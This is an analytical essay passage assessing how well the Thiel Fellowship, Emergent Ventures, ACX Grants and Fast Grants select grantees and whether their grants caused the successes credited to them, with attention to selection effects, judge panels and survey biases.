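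A rate of 4% would be implausibly high for ordinary students, but the fellows were the top half a per cent of an ambitious group of applicants. Palmer Luckey meant to apply but missed the deadline, then founded the virtual reality company Oculus and later the defence company Anduril. But his case doesn't show what happens without Thiel's support, because Thiel funded Oculus and his firm incubated Anduril.

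Gu is stronger evidence that the grant had an effect. He joined with an idea he soon abandoned, and he says he found a very meaningful portion of Upstart's investors through the fellowship's networks. Newsweek wrote that the Thiel name almost guaranteed that investors would listen to a fellow's pitch. This certification effect may be worth more than $100,000 to a 19-year-old without a degree.

The fellowship probably has a smaller effect on recent fellows, because it now picks people who have already shown that they can raise money. Specter's *Thiel Fellows 2026* (2026) describes what the new class had done before selection. Samuel Carvalho's company, Praso, had raised $14.5 million, so the $250,000 award adds less than 2%. Ishan Gupta's AI recruiting company had over 3,000 customers, and Harry O'Connor already had a grant from Emergent Ventures, which Thiel's foundation had helped to start.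 Specter sells data on start-ups and gets at least one detail wrong (the size of the previous award), but the pattern is clear. Picking people later should raise the share of fellows who succeed but lower the share of those successes that the grant caused.

Thiel has also said that he can't expand the programme much beyond 20 people a year, because a bigger class would include people who were not ready and his staff would not know how to develop them. If he is right, the staff's skill is mainly in choosing fellows.

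Comparing the fellows with rejected finalists would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose the foundation followed 271 rejected finalists and counted three founders. If the grant had no effect, a gap as wide as 11 to 3 would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. A more common outcome, such as running a venture with paying customers after five years, would give a clearer answer.

### From $100 billion to $750 billion

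The counts have risen quickly since 2023. By 2025 the fellowship's website listed 26 billion-dollar companies, and Sourcery gave a success rate of 13.79% across 290 fellows, or 40 people. The number of fellows had grown by only 19 since Brown and Dewey made their count, so at least ten of the additional founders must already have been fellows at that time.

Some of those companies had grown in the meantime, but the total also depends on how people count. *Thiel Foundation Reveals 2024 Class Of Thiel Fellows* (Chowdhry, 2024) reports that three fellows from that year, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, founded the same AI hiring company, Mercor. They add three to a count of founders but one to a count of companies. Their outcomes are also tied, so the success rate depends more on luck than it would if each had a separate company. Another fellow's video company, Loom, fell just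 short of the threshold for the list when it agreed to a sale at $975 million in 2023.

Sourcery calls its rate the highest among leading universities and programmes. The comparison with universities means little, since most of their students never try to start a company. Using the higher figure to estimate the grant's effect also requires a more generous count of the fellows who would have succeeded without it.

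Estimates of the companies' total value vary even more. Arshad (2025), in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, put it at over $100 billion. The three companies the article profiles, Figma, Scale AI and Mercor, are together worth about $71 billion. Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network that 2014 fellow Vitalik Buterin co-founded, was worth about $200 billion in October 2023, so Arshad's total either excludes Ethereum or is badly out of date.

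Sourcery's total was $550 billion when its host recorded the interview. The host then learned that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had been a fellow, and raised the total to "over $750 billion". The increase relied on an upcoming financing round that would value Anthropic at $170 billion. Adding that valuation gives $720 billion, not $750 billion, which is still an increase of almost a third from one overlooked fellow.

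These sums include, as credit for the fellowship, the whole value of anything a fellow helped to found. Lucy Guo left Scale AI years before it was worth $29 billion. Olah won his fellowship in 2012 and worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic with several other people. Ethereum's figure is the market price of a cryptocurrency, which isn't the same as the value of a company. Prices can also fall. Forbes estimated Field's fortune, which includes 9% of Figma, at $6.6 billion in August 2025 and $1.1 billion in June 2026. The Thiel Foundation's phrase in April 2026, "hundreds of billions of dollars", is vague enough to remain accurate after such changes, but it has the same problem of how much value to credit to the fellowship.

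### The other fellows

About a quarter of the fellows went back to college to finish their degrees, according to the Wall Street Journal. Thiel said they got much more out of it by returning after they had started a business, and that the other 75% "didn't need a college degree". But not returning doesn't show that they didn't need a degree, because people may stay away for lack of money or time, or out of embarrassment. A quarter of 271 is about 68 people, so even if none of them was among the 11 founders, around 190 fellows are in neither group, and we can't learn anything about them from the published totals.

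Some fellows' ventures failed badly. Tom Currier's shared housing company collapsed after two years, and its tenants faced eviction. Andrew Hsu raised $1.5 million for an educational games company, then laid off most of its 20 employees in 2012 amid accusations that it was a sweatshop. The fellowship's leaders told the Wall Street Journal that some people had turned out to be better at applying for the fellowship than at running a business.

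Published accounts name some of the fellows who went into research but don't count them. Deming left the laboratory for investing and now runs a fund for companies that work on ageing. Olah, the best-known researcher among the fellows, founded *Distill*, a journal that set out to explain AI clearly. Brown and Dewey praised him for it in 2023 without mentioning Anthropic, which was already worth more than $1 billion, so they had probably left a founder out of their count of 11. The fellowship gave Olah two years without a degree course or an employer, and he then did much of his research inside large AI laboratories. His career fits Thiel's view that science is hard to start alone, but it also suggests that a young researcher can use a period of independence to get into an institution without the usual degree.

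## Emergent Ventures and ACX Grants, 2018–2026

Emergent Ventures leaves the choice of grantees to one man, Tyler Cowen, whereas the Thiel Fellowship has staff who read applications and interview candidates. Emergent Ventures also usually gives much less, and in spring 2019 its median grant was between $10,000 and $25,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started a similar scheme, ACX Grants, named after his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cowen has argued at more length that one person should decide, while Alexander has published far more about how his decisions turned out.

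### How Cowen chooses

An Emergent Ventures application is about 1,500 words long. Cowen described his review process in Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*. He stacks the printed applications at home, reads them all, and sometimes asks applicants for more information. He sends many to outside reviewers with expertise in technical subjects he knows less well, but he makes the decisions. He gives rejected applicants no feedback because there are too many of them, though they may reapply.

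Some borderline applications fail because they are ambitious but too vague to convince Cowen that the plan is feasible. Others are clever but concern a subject that already attracts plenty of money. In response to a questionnaire about scholars' most common mistakes, Cowen suggested timidity.

Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort* lists 16 grants from 2018, including travel money for an Argentine hitchhiker, support for a local newspaper in Chester, Pennsylvania, and a two-year pledge to a doctoral student studying whether RNA stores memories. Many recent winners are still at school, including at least six in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 49th cohort* (2025), one of them a 14-year-old in Vancouver who works on robotics.

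Cowen also uses small grants to find out who deserves larger ones, which he expects to give to people who make progress. The Carnegie Institution's executive committee had the same idea in 1902, but it wanted beginners to work under supervision, which Cowen does not require.

### The argument against committees

Cowen set out his reasons in *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*. He thinks that large foundations favour work that already has funding, give too many people a veto, and prefer big grants to small ones.

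If four officials can each veto a proposal, and each independently has a 70% chance of approving it, the proposal will pass only 24% of the time. Unusual proposals fare worse in practice, because recommending something risky or controversial to one's superiors seldom helps an official's career.

Foundations prefer large grants because each grant has fixed costs. If checking and approving any grant takes $5,000 of staff time, that overhead is 1% of a $500,000 grant but half of a $10,000 one. Foundations therefore have a good reason to refuse small requests, and people stop making them.

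Cowen's remedy is to have one person evaluate proposals, so that there is only a single layer of "no". He compares this evaluator to a cook at a Singaporean food stall, who has low costs and can impose his own taste. Once the evaluator has spent the money, the "pop-up foundation" closes, and he has no staff whose jobs he must protect. Cowen expected most of the projects he funded to fail. According to the blog New Savanna, which quotes his 2018 announcement, he thought at least 2% of philanthropy should work this way.

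Emergent Ventures has been less of a pop-up than this suggests. Cowen told the Chronicle that its formal overhead costs were zero, but that figure leaves out the unpaid hours he spends reading. The scheme has also kept running, going from its 49th cohort in November 2025 to its 59th in September 2026, or about one a month.

### Who hears about it

Cowen avoids advertising to keep from being overwhelmed with applications. He relies instead on his blog and on recommendations, which he receives almost every day. Much of the selection therefore happens before anyone applies.

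He publishes no acceptance rate, and one would be hard to interpret. Suppose he would want to fund 50 people. If he advertised widely and they were among 1,000 applicants, he would accept 5%. If he kept quiet and only 200 people applied, including the same 50, he would accept 25%. The second rate looks much less selective, but he would fund the same people. Keeping quiet would also save him about 270 hours of reading, assuming 20 minutes per application.

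The saving has a drawback if some of the 50 never hear of the scheme. They would be missing from the counts of both winners and rejected applicants. In George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021), Cowen said people could win the grants without connections. That may be true, but people often need a connection to hear about the grants, or at least a habit of reading economics blogs in English.

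Distance is less of a barrier. Recent winners live in Izmir, Kuala Lumpur and Gothenburg, though a teenager in Gothenburg who follows the same websites as one in Boston is closer to Cowen's circle than the distance suggests. Politics may also put some people off. The Mercatus Center has libertarian roots, Charles Koch sits on its board, and Cowen declined to name some of the scheme's early donors. He says he does not want to produce right-leaning entrepreneurs, but left-wing organisers might still not apply.

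Emergent Ventures has created special programmes that may reach further. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists dedicated support for projects in India, in Africa and the Caribbean, and in Ukraine, with a minimum age of 13. In April 2022 Cowen announced a fund to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies, according to EA Forum. The main programme now also backs some work on AI policy and safety. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026) lists an 18-year-old Swede working on AI evaluations and two people in Brussels who want to prepare Europe for transformative AI.

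### A list of winners

By May 2021 Emergent Ventures had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects, according to George Mason University. Most of that money was probably for its Covid-19 offshoot, Fast Grants, which raised over $50 million. The only recent total, more than 1,000 people funded, comes from an unofficial profile, YesPress' *Tyler Cowen*. That is plausible, since 59 cohorts the size of the first would total about 940 grants.

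Cowen announces each cohort as a list of names with a few words on each project, such as "orbital space debris". The lists omit the size of the grants and the outcomes of earlier ones. Nabeel Qureshi's *Emergent Ventures Winners*, an independent website, collects them in a searchable database that anyone can download. A researcher could use it to follow every winner, but not the people Cowen rejected, whose names are private.

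Grantees owe no regular reports, only a short description of what they accomplished. Cowen told the Chronicle that he wants an alternative to foundations' consultants, metrics and "feedback loops", though he does not think these are necessarily a waste of time. He wants something closer to the great American donors of the industrial era, who worried much less about measuring outcomes. He would count the scheme a success if others copied it, and hoped for a dozen or 20 imitators.

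Emergent Ventures has inspired at least one imitator. *Microgrant open to anyone thinking to make a positive* invites applications for up to £1,000 and tells readers to think of Cowen's scheme. But imitation is weak evidence that a method chooses people well, because donors can copy it for being quick, cheap and enjoyable.

The Chronicle interviewed two early winners, and neither depended on the money. Leonard Bogdonoff, who was building a database of graffiti with $10,000 from Cowen, said the money was not "make-or-break" and that access to Cowen's circle was worth much more. Harshita Arora, a 17-year-old programmer from India, already had most of her living expenses and equipment covered and planned to spend her grant on conferences and meetings with experts. Two people interviewed within months of winning can't represent a thousand winners, but their answers suggest that some of the benefit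 comes from introductions and the certification effect.

### Judging 656 proposals

Alexander announced ACX Grants in November 2021, planning to give away $250,000, according to EA Forum's *Scott Alexander*. With contributions from other donors, the total reached $1.5 million, and 656 people applied.

He described the experience the following February in Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*. He knew the theory of choosing good charities but found it almost useless for comparing $60,000 for computer simulations of possible antibiotics with $60,000 for a professor's study of gender norms. He could look up how many people die of resistant infections, but he had no idea whether the simulations had a 10% or a 0.00001% chance of finding a new drug. Everyone had told him to answer applicants within a month or two, which left no time to investigate each proposal.

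Alexander took the consequences of mistakes seriously because he compared his grants with malaria prevention, which saves a life for about $5,000. At that rate, $1.5 million would have saved 300 people. Cowen compares his grants with what cautious foundations do, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Alexander turned to other people for help. Effective altruism organisations, which try to find the most useful ways to give, lent him experts on global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. For biology, he assembled a panel of an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a graduate student who commented on his blog, and a woman he had once met at a party.

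He then found that the five biology judges' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. His own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. By a standard formula, the average of five such ratings would correlate at about 0.86 with the average from five similar judges, so a panel is much more consistent than any one member. Biologists can still share a mistake, but a judge whose ratings barely track theirs is unlikely to be picking the best biology.

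The panel still missed things. After it approved one company's science, a friend of Alexander's who invests in start-ups raised two questions Alexander had not thought to ask: why the company's previous backer had not funded the next stage, and why an impressive executive no longer appeared in its reports.

Alexander found credentials more tempting than he had expected. He was astonished that a project advised by the Harvard geneticist George Church needed his money, until he received several more such applications and learned that Church advises many biology start-ups. Some applicants wanted a small grant mainly to show other funders that Alexander had approved of them. He worried that if every funder relied on the others, a long list of supporters might reflect very little independent judgement.

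Alexander also concluded that equal grants made little sense. One project might be ten or a hundred times as valuable as another, but most applicants had asked for $50,000 to $100,000 because he had named that as the maximum. He dropped the five or six weakest grants and gave their money to a group developing oxfendazole, a deworming drug. Because AI safety had plenty of funders at the time, he passed AI proposals to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had offered to pay for every good one.

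### What happened to 73 projects

After a year, Alexander asked the grantees for updates and a score out of 10 for their own progress, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* reports an average of 6.5. Of the 33 scores he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. Alexander suggested that people had been too modest when they applied, were exaggerating their progress, or had been unexpectedly lucky.

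This was partly luck, because the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, had just started spending heavily. It gave several grantees much more than Alexander had, and he thought that drawing attention to them might have been his scheme's most important result. The exchange collapsed later that year, so follow-on money from this period is poor evidence of a project's quality.

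In June 2025 Alexander published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* on Astral Codex Ten. It covers 40 projects from the first round after three years and 33 from the second round, in 2024, after one year. He printed most updates in the grantees' own words and added comments but no scores. The early scores were poor predictors of how projects turned out. A team developing software for drug trials had given itself 10, but left the project for AI safety research after GPT-4 appeared. Another team had given itself 5 because it thought its tutoring software probably would not work. It reused parts of the code in a different tutoring program and later founded a start-up with venture capital. It directly credits the grant for the start-up.

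Seventeen of the 73 projects sent no update. They were 13 of the 40 older projects and 4 of the 33 newer ones, so grantees seem to stop reporting as time passes. A missing update doesn't mean that a project failed. One of the 17 is the Good Science Project, whose proposals for reforming American research funding have reached Congress. Another produced a peer-reviewed paper, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Alexander could find no trace of two others.

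The follow-up includes projects that failed. Two grantees returned the money, and Alexander wrote that a group making open-source vaccines had "mostly fizzled out", which he thought he should have predicted. Other projects clearly succeeded. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, received $20,000 and now has more than 150,000 markets. More than 11,000 Nigerian health workers have completed a newborn care course that a grant helped to evaluate.

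Some grants went to people who wanted to work on AI safety. One anonymous grantee used the money to travel to job interviews and now leads AI safety research at a university. Luca De Leo, in Argentina, received help to start in the field and was "90% sure" that applying was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. De Leo's case is better evidence that the grant mattered, because someone who could win a professorship might have found the travel money elsewhere.

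Alexander tried to estimate the value of the whole scheme, which had cost about $3 million. He valued the companies that came out of it at $50 million. An early investor typically gets about 5%, which would be worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies, so if the charities did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million.

He called this a sanity check, and it is little more than that. An investor who put $20,000 into Manifold would have received 5% only if the company was worth $400,000 at the time. The sum also gives the grants full credit for companies that might have started without them, as the Thiel Fellowship's totals do. And the companies' prices don't show whether a charity's lobbying or a scientist's paper did any good.

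### Credentials, and the applicants he turned down

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams. His best example was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had studied at Yale, worked at Google and already had money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation persuaded an American egg producer to identify male chicks before they hatch, so that it would not have to kill them afterwards. The organisation says outside evaluators think this brought adoption forward by more than seven years. Alexander wondered whether such a well-connected group should have needed his help.

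A commenter replied that selection could explain the pattern. If Alexander was better at judging people with familiar credentials, he would have made fewer mistakes in choosing them, and they would have done better as a group even if just as many talented people lacked credentials. The objection is fair, but his picks without credentials still did worse, and he would need to get better at judging such applicants before funding more of them.

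He also concluded that quick email replies and clear writing predicted success, and that his doubts about how a project would pay off were nearly always right. These lessons are plausible, but he drew them from the people he had funded. Another commenter suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress anyway. That would show how many good projects he had missed, and whether rejected applicants who replied slowly had also done well.

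It would also give him a comparison group. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the third round funded 42 of 654 applications, and that many of the other 612 were rejected for contingent reasons, such as a conflict of interest or the lack of an evaluator who understood the subject. Those reasons have little to do with a project's quality, so surveying those applicants would be more informative than surveying all 612. He could ask them whether they got money elsewhere, since that would complicate the comparison.

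| | Emergent Ventures cohort lists | ACX Grants reports |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | Names and a few words | Names, apart from a few who asked for secrecy |
| Number of applicants | Not given | 656 in the first round, 654 in the third |
| Results | Not given | Grantees' accounts, with Alexander's comments |
| Failures | Not given | Some, including two returned grants |
| Rejected applicants' progress | Not given | Not given |

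Cowen publishes lists of winners, and readers may later notice the ones who became famous. Alexander also reports stalled projects, and his readers can correct him. Trevor Klee, a grantee, commented that Alexander had mistaken the $14 million another company had raised for its valuation. Neither set of records can separate the effect of the grants from the effect of selecting promising people, but Alexander's gives some idea of how often his grants achieve anything.

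### One judge or several

A funder can take advice without slowing down, though Cowen's claim that layers of approval cause delay is convincing. Alexander consulted panels of experts on 656 proposals and still announced his winners by the end of 2021, within two months of opening the scheme. In 2025 he closed applications on 15 August and had chosen grantees before November. Cowen does not publish his response times, so the two schemes can't be compared on speed.

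His argument about unusual projects depends on how many solo judges there are. Suppose one judge in five would like a particular odd proposal. A committee of five that needs a majority would approve it about 6% of the time, and a single judge would approve it 20% of the time. If the applicant could try five judges with their own budgets, the chance of at least one yes would be 67%. Most of the gain therefore comes from having many independent judges. Cowen seems to agree, since he wants competing "chefs" rather than a larger Emergent Ventures. New Savanna also argues that many people should each place a few bets, because success depends on the fit between a person's talent and what society can use, which nobody can reliably foresee.

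The calculation requires independent judges, but the existing ones overlap. Emergent Ventures funded a Nigerian researcher who studies viruses that kill bacteria before ACX Grants did, and Cowen later funded an African urban research centre that ACX Grants had supported. A second judge who reads the same blogs adds less information than an independent one would.

Alexander's figures suggest that a solo judge is weakest outside his own subject. He relied on others for biology but considered himself plausibly an expert on prediction markets. His grants in that field included Manifold, but also a forecasting wiki that is now mostly inactive. One reader of Astral Codex Ten warned that relying on experts would reproduce the choices of established funders, who have more practice, and waste Alexander's own perspective.

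He sometimes overrode that caution. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) lists $20,000 for a team building drones that hunt mosquitoes, which he gave even though his evaluators didn't know enough about drones to check the calculations. A year later the team had sonar that could track a mosquito from more than three metres away, but it had not yet killed one. A committee might well have refused the grant, and it was a small sum to risk.

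Conflicts of interest are harder for one person to handle. Alexander refused to judge one application because he thought he was dating the applicant. In 2025, two evaluators' own projects each won $50,000. He brought in an outside funder to share the cost, which helps, but the evaluators were still part of the group that helped him choose. Cowen relies on past winners for recommendations, so he must often decide whether to fund a friend of someone he has already backed.

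Both schemes also depend on their founders' time. Cowen said early on that he could not increase his grants tenfold because each one needs his attention. Alexander ended his 2022 essay by saying he hoped to invent a new kind of institution so that he would never have to run a grants round again. He has since run two more, with a charity called Manifund handling the payments, and expects the next in late 2026 or early 2027. A researcher who ran out of money in early 2022 would have waited more than a year for the second round. Alexander's essay mentions that another economist, Shruti Rajagopalan, works on Emergent Ventures with Cowen, which has made it a little less dependent on him.

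The most serious objection concerns projects that could do harm. If one judge in five fails to see the danger, a dangerous proposal has the same 67% chance with five solo funders as an odd one. Alexander's biologists sometimes disagreed about such dangers. One would praise a proposal for the interesting things it would let people do with viruses, and another would point out that it would also allow bioterrorism. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander turned some projects down because a reviewer feared such misuse. Cowen's case against vetoes is strong for a graffiti database or a podcast, where a failure costs the donor $10,000, but much weaker for research that could hurt people who had no part in the decision.

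## Fast Grants, 2020–2022, and what followed

Cowen soon tested his ideas about quick decisions on a much larger scale. In March 2020, according to Fortune (2023), he and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, agreed in a five-minute phone call to start a fund for Covid-19 research. Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing government grants on the new virus. Cowen and Collison launched Fast Grants with the Berkeley bioengineer Patrick Hsu about ten days after having the idea.

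They could start quickly because the Mercatus Center already had a system for paying Emergent Ventures grantees. It handled the new money for less than 3% in overhead, and four part-time staff did the remaining work. Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020) announced the scheme with more than $10 million available. Several people then gave over $1 million each without speaking to the founders, who noticed that individuals were much more willing to give than organisations.

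### The form and the conditions

The founders designed an application that a scientist could finish in under 30 minutes. According to the Fast Grants website, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to run their own research group at an academic institution, need more money, and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. These rules excluded unaffiliated individuals and people who only had an idea.

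Fast Grants were project grants with very loose conditions. Recipients could spend the money on any Covid-19 research. They had to send monthly updates for six months, each as short as a paragraph, and post their papers publicly when they submitted them to a journal. Universities could keep no more than 10% for overheads.

The short form saved applicants a great deal of time. If each of the roughly 6,000 applications took half an hour, scientists spent about 3,000 hours applying for some 260 grants, or 12 hours per grant. A scientist interviewed by Asparouhova (2023) in *Early stage funding markets for science* said that an ordinary grant proposal took at least a month of full-time work. If a proposal takes 160 hours and one in five succeeds, scientists spend 800 hours for each grant awarded. The month is one person's estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the short form took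 far less time per grant.

### How the reviewers chose

The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week. They had recruited 20 reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories. Software the founders wrote assigned the applications and tracked the scores. At least three reviewers read every funded application.

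The founders looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported, even if the others did not. Asparouhova calls this looking for a champion instead of a consensus. The panel then recommended projects to Emergent Ventures, which made the final decisions.

Reviewers had to use the champion rule sparingly. Suppose three people read each application and voted independently, and one strong vote was enough to fund it. To fund about 4% of applications, each reviewer could strongly support only about one in 70. The rule helped projects that divided the panel, but only if at least one reviewer liked them a great deal.

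The founders have not explained how they combined the scores, chose between equally rated projects or handled conflicts of interest. The website's list of recipients includes Hsu himself, for work on biological markers of Covid-19. That doesn't show that he influenced the decision, but the published rules do not identify who assessed his application. Alexander has been much more open about this in his accounts of ACX Grants.

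According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, Fast Grants made 127 awards worth about $21 million in its first round, so 3.2% of the first 4,000 applicants succeeded. Later applicants had a better chance, with roughly 130 awards from a little over 2,000 applications, which brought the rate for the whole programme to about 4.3%. Even the later rate was well below the success rate of around 20% that Asparouhova gives for research project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

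### Two days, ten days and two weeks

Despite the promise of a decision within 48 hours, people who applied on the first day had to wait at least five days for an award. According to the website, as quoted by Business Insider (2020), applications would open on 7 April and nobody would receive an award before 12 April, to give the reviewers time to calibrate their judgements.

At least one recipient waited much longer than 48 hours. Research Money reports that the Toronto paediatrician Jonathan Maguire applied on 6 April, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The first date is a day before the official opening, so one of the two may be slightly wrong. Maguire's dates come from the Thistledown Foundation, a donor that had set aside $5 million for Canadian applicants, and they may not be typical.

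When the founders opened a second round on 12 July 2020, they replaced the two-day target with a promise to answer within 14 days. Many of the obvious projects were under way by then, and the science had advanced enough that new proposals needed closer study.

| Funding | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, April 2020 | 48 hours promised, with no awards before 12 April | Application to decision |
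| Maguire's grant, April 2020 | 10 days, then 4 more | Application to decision, then to payment |
| Fast Grants, July 2020 | Up to 14 days | Application to decision |
| What applicants expected elsewhere in 2020 | 4 to 6 months | Wait for money |
| NIH, ordinary grants | 200 to 600 days | Application to decision |

The founders took the last figure from the NIH's own guidance, and by that measure their second round was at least 14 times as fast. But that figure describes the NIH's normal process, not its response to the pandemic. A fairer comparison is the four to six months that applicants mentioned to Cowen's team in what he called an informal poll, though that is still a long time in an epidemic. In May 2020, Berkeley's press office reported that the NIH had not yet approved any of the university's many Covid-19 proposals.

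Some public money also went out as rapid grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which has made them since 1990 and can approve them without outside reviewers. Asparouhova reports that the NSF's budget for these grants rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, more than twice what Fast Grants gave away. The individual grants were smaller, with a limit of $200,000. The increase suggests that a government agency can expand a quick grant scheme in an emergency if it already has one, though Asparouhova does not say how long the NSF took to decide, so it may not have been as fast as Fast Grants.

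### What the recipients said

In 2021 the founders surveyed their recipients and published the results in an essay that Marginal Revolution excerpted. Besides the 64% who said the work would not have happened without the grant, 32% said the money had sped it up by "a few months". If these were alternative answers to one question, hardly any recipients thought the grant had made no difference.

The essay gives percentages without the number of people who answered. If 100 of the 260 recipients did, the 64% would be 64 people, or about a quarter of all recipients. The founders themselves thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and that the grants had sped up some important work by perhaps six months. The Audacious Project, one of their donors, had promised in advance, in *Fast Grants*, to speed research up by as much as six to nine months.

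In a pandemic, the difference between research that would not have happened without a grant and research that would have happened later is smaller than it looks. A saliva test was very useful in the summer of 2020 and much less useful two years later. The difference is much larger for research without a deadline.

The founders could have checked the recipients' answers against what happened to the people they rejected. If 64% of the funded projects depended on the grant, about 36% of equally good projects should have gone ahead without one. The reviewing software recorded scores, so the founders could have written to, say, the 200 highest-ranked rejected applicants. If 130 of them (65%) had done the work anyway, the recipients were probably exaggerating. The comparison would be rough, because the recipients were presumably a little stronger and so better able to find other money.

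The survey also asked about science funding in general, and 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. If they could spend their existing funding without restrictions, 78% would change their research "a lot", 62% would work outside their usual field and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely. Gratitude to Fast Grants should affect these answers less, since they concern other funders. But the answers about unrestricted funding are predictions, and they come from scientists who had sought an alternative to the usual funders. When the MacArthur Foundation surveyed people it had given unrestricted money, 29% said they had changed direction because of it.

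### A saliva test, a drug trial and a late vaccine

The founders' main example of success is SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 test developed at Yale. Early in the pandemic, testing depended on long nasal swabs, which were scarce and had to be inserted by a trained clinician. The Yale team compared swabs with saliva from the same patients and found that saliva detected the virus more reliably, and that self-collected saliva samples varied less than self-collected swabs. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), the Food and Drug Administration gave the test emergency approval in August 2020, four months after Fast Grants opened. The founders say the team could not get money quickly enough from Yale's School of Public Health.

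This is good evidence that the grant mattered to the Yale team, but weaker evidence that patients would have had no saliva test without it. The programme also funded Steven Friedman in Toronto to check saliva against swabs. When two groups are pursuing the same idea, losing one usually delays the result rather than preventing it.

The largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University, who helped to lead the TOGETHER trial of possible Covid-19 treatments. His team had tested 11 treatments within that one trial by January 2022. In the trial, fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%, and doctors in Ontario and elsewhere added the drug to their guidelines. The result came from a single trial, and later trials can overturn such findings. Mills told Research Money that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial, and that quick money helped his team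 start recruiting patients in Brazil.

The founders funded a number of other drug trials in the United States, hoping that an existing medicine would work. Very few took place, usually because university ethics boards, which must approve research on people, were slow even during the pandemic. A funding decision in two days did little to help a trial that then waited months for permission to begin. The website lists planned American trials of prazosin, a common drug for other conditions, and of sobetirome, but not what became of them.

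John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, got permission for his project, but his results came late. His laboratory normally engineers viruses to attack tumours, and he used his grant to turn one into a Covid-19 vaccine. In December 2021, about a year after other vaccines had reached the public, his team reported strong immune responses in mice and monkeys. The project did not help to end the emergency, but it produced a biosensor that laboratories around the world have used to screen drugs, and its early data led to a large Canadian government grant. Bell told Research Money that he could not have used his cancer research funding for this work.

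By mid-2021 about 356 papers credited Fast Grants, roughly one for every $140,000. The count is weak evidence of what the money caused, because the programme only funded people who had already started. One of the highly cited papers the founders mention mapped how the virus's proteins attach to human ones. Its abstract cites over 2.3 million infections and 160,000 deaths, totals the world passed around 20 April 2020, about a week after the first awards. The grant may have paid for the final stages or follow-up work, but it can't have paid for much of the study.

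The founders admitted that many grants had led to nothing useful, and that Fast Grants had not changed the timeline for vaccines. They credited three NIH grants, made before 2020, with giving vaccine developers a stable form of the virus's spike protein, which both Moderna and BioNTech used. So the NIH, a slower funder, had paid for some of the most valuable research of the pandemic years before anyone knew it was urgent.

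### Thin review and famous universities

Critics can fairly call the review thin. The founders estimated that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in all. That comes to four to eight minutes for each of the 6,000 applications, across all its readers. The reviewers presumably spent less on most of them. If they rejected 5,000 in two minutes each, they had 14 to 38 minutes for each of the other 1,000. The founders described the early applications as serious, with almost no spam, so the reviewers probably rejected some good projects after only a few minutes.

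The founders replied that they were trying to find promising projects quickly, and made no attempt at perfection or fairness. They doubted that more time would have changed many decisions, though they did not recommend a 48-hour limit for all research. They could have tested whether more time would have changed decisions by giving a second panel longer to review a few hundred of the same applications. Whether slower review picks better research is a separate question, which economists have studied for ordinary peer review.

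A second objection is that a large share of the grants went to the top 20 institutions, although the reviewers gave no formal credit for reputation. The founders had expected scientists at the best universities to find money easily, leaving Fast Grants to discover good work elsewhere. The website names about 110 recipients, and 27 of them worked at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco. Others worked at institutions such as Ohio University and the University of Kansas.

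The founders concluded that even elite scientists were short of money, since many of these recipients had little or no other funding when they applied. They may be right, but the way they ran the programme could also have produced the tilt towards the top 20. The reviewers came from leading universities, and with a short form and a few minutes to read it, they had little to judge by besides a familiar name. The rule about existing projects also favoured large laboratories, which could switch to the new virus first. The share of applications that came from the top 20 would help separate these explanations, but the founders have not published it.

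Some critics objected more to the donors than to the method. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that very large grants to individuals can be "deeply problematic". Some scientists had complained to him that technology donors saw science as one more industry to disrupt and did not understand how different fields work. He was discussing Silicon Valley's science philanthropy as a whole, and the complaint applies less to a fund whose reviewers were all biomedical scientists.

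Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the new donors' experiments but said that most efforts to improve science lack good evidence of whether they work. His organisation had received a Fast Grant, so he had little reason to be hostile. The criticism applies to Fast Grants, because its founders surveyed only grant recipients.

### What the emergency supplied

In April 2020 nearly everyone agreed on the problem to solve. Reviewers could ask whether a project was likely to help against one disease within six months, which is much easier to answer in a few minutes than whether it will matter in ten years. Alexander couldn't use a question like that because he had to compare antibiotics with research on gender norms.

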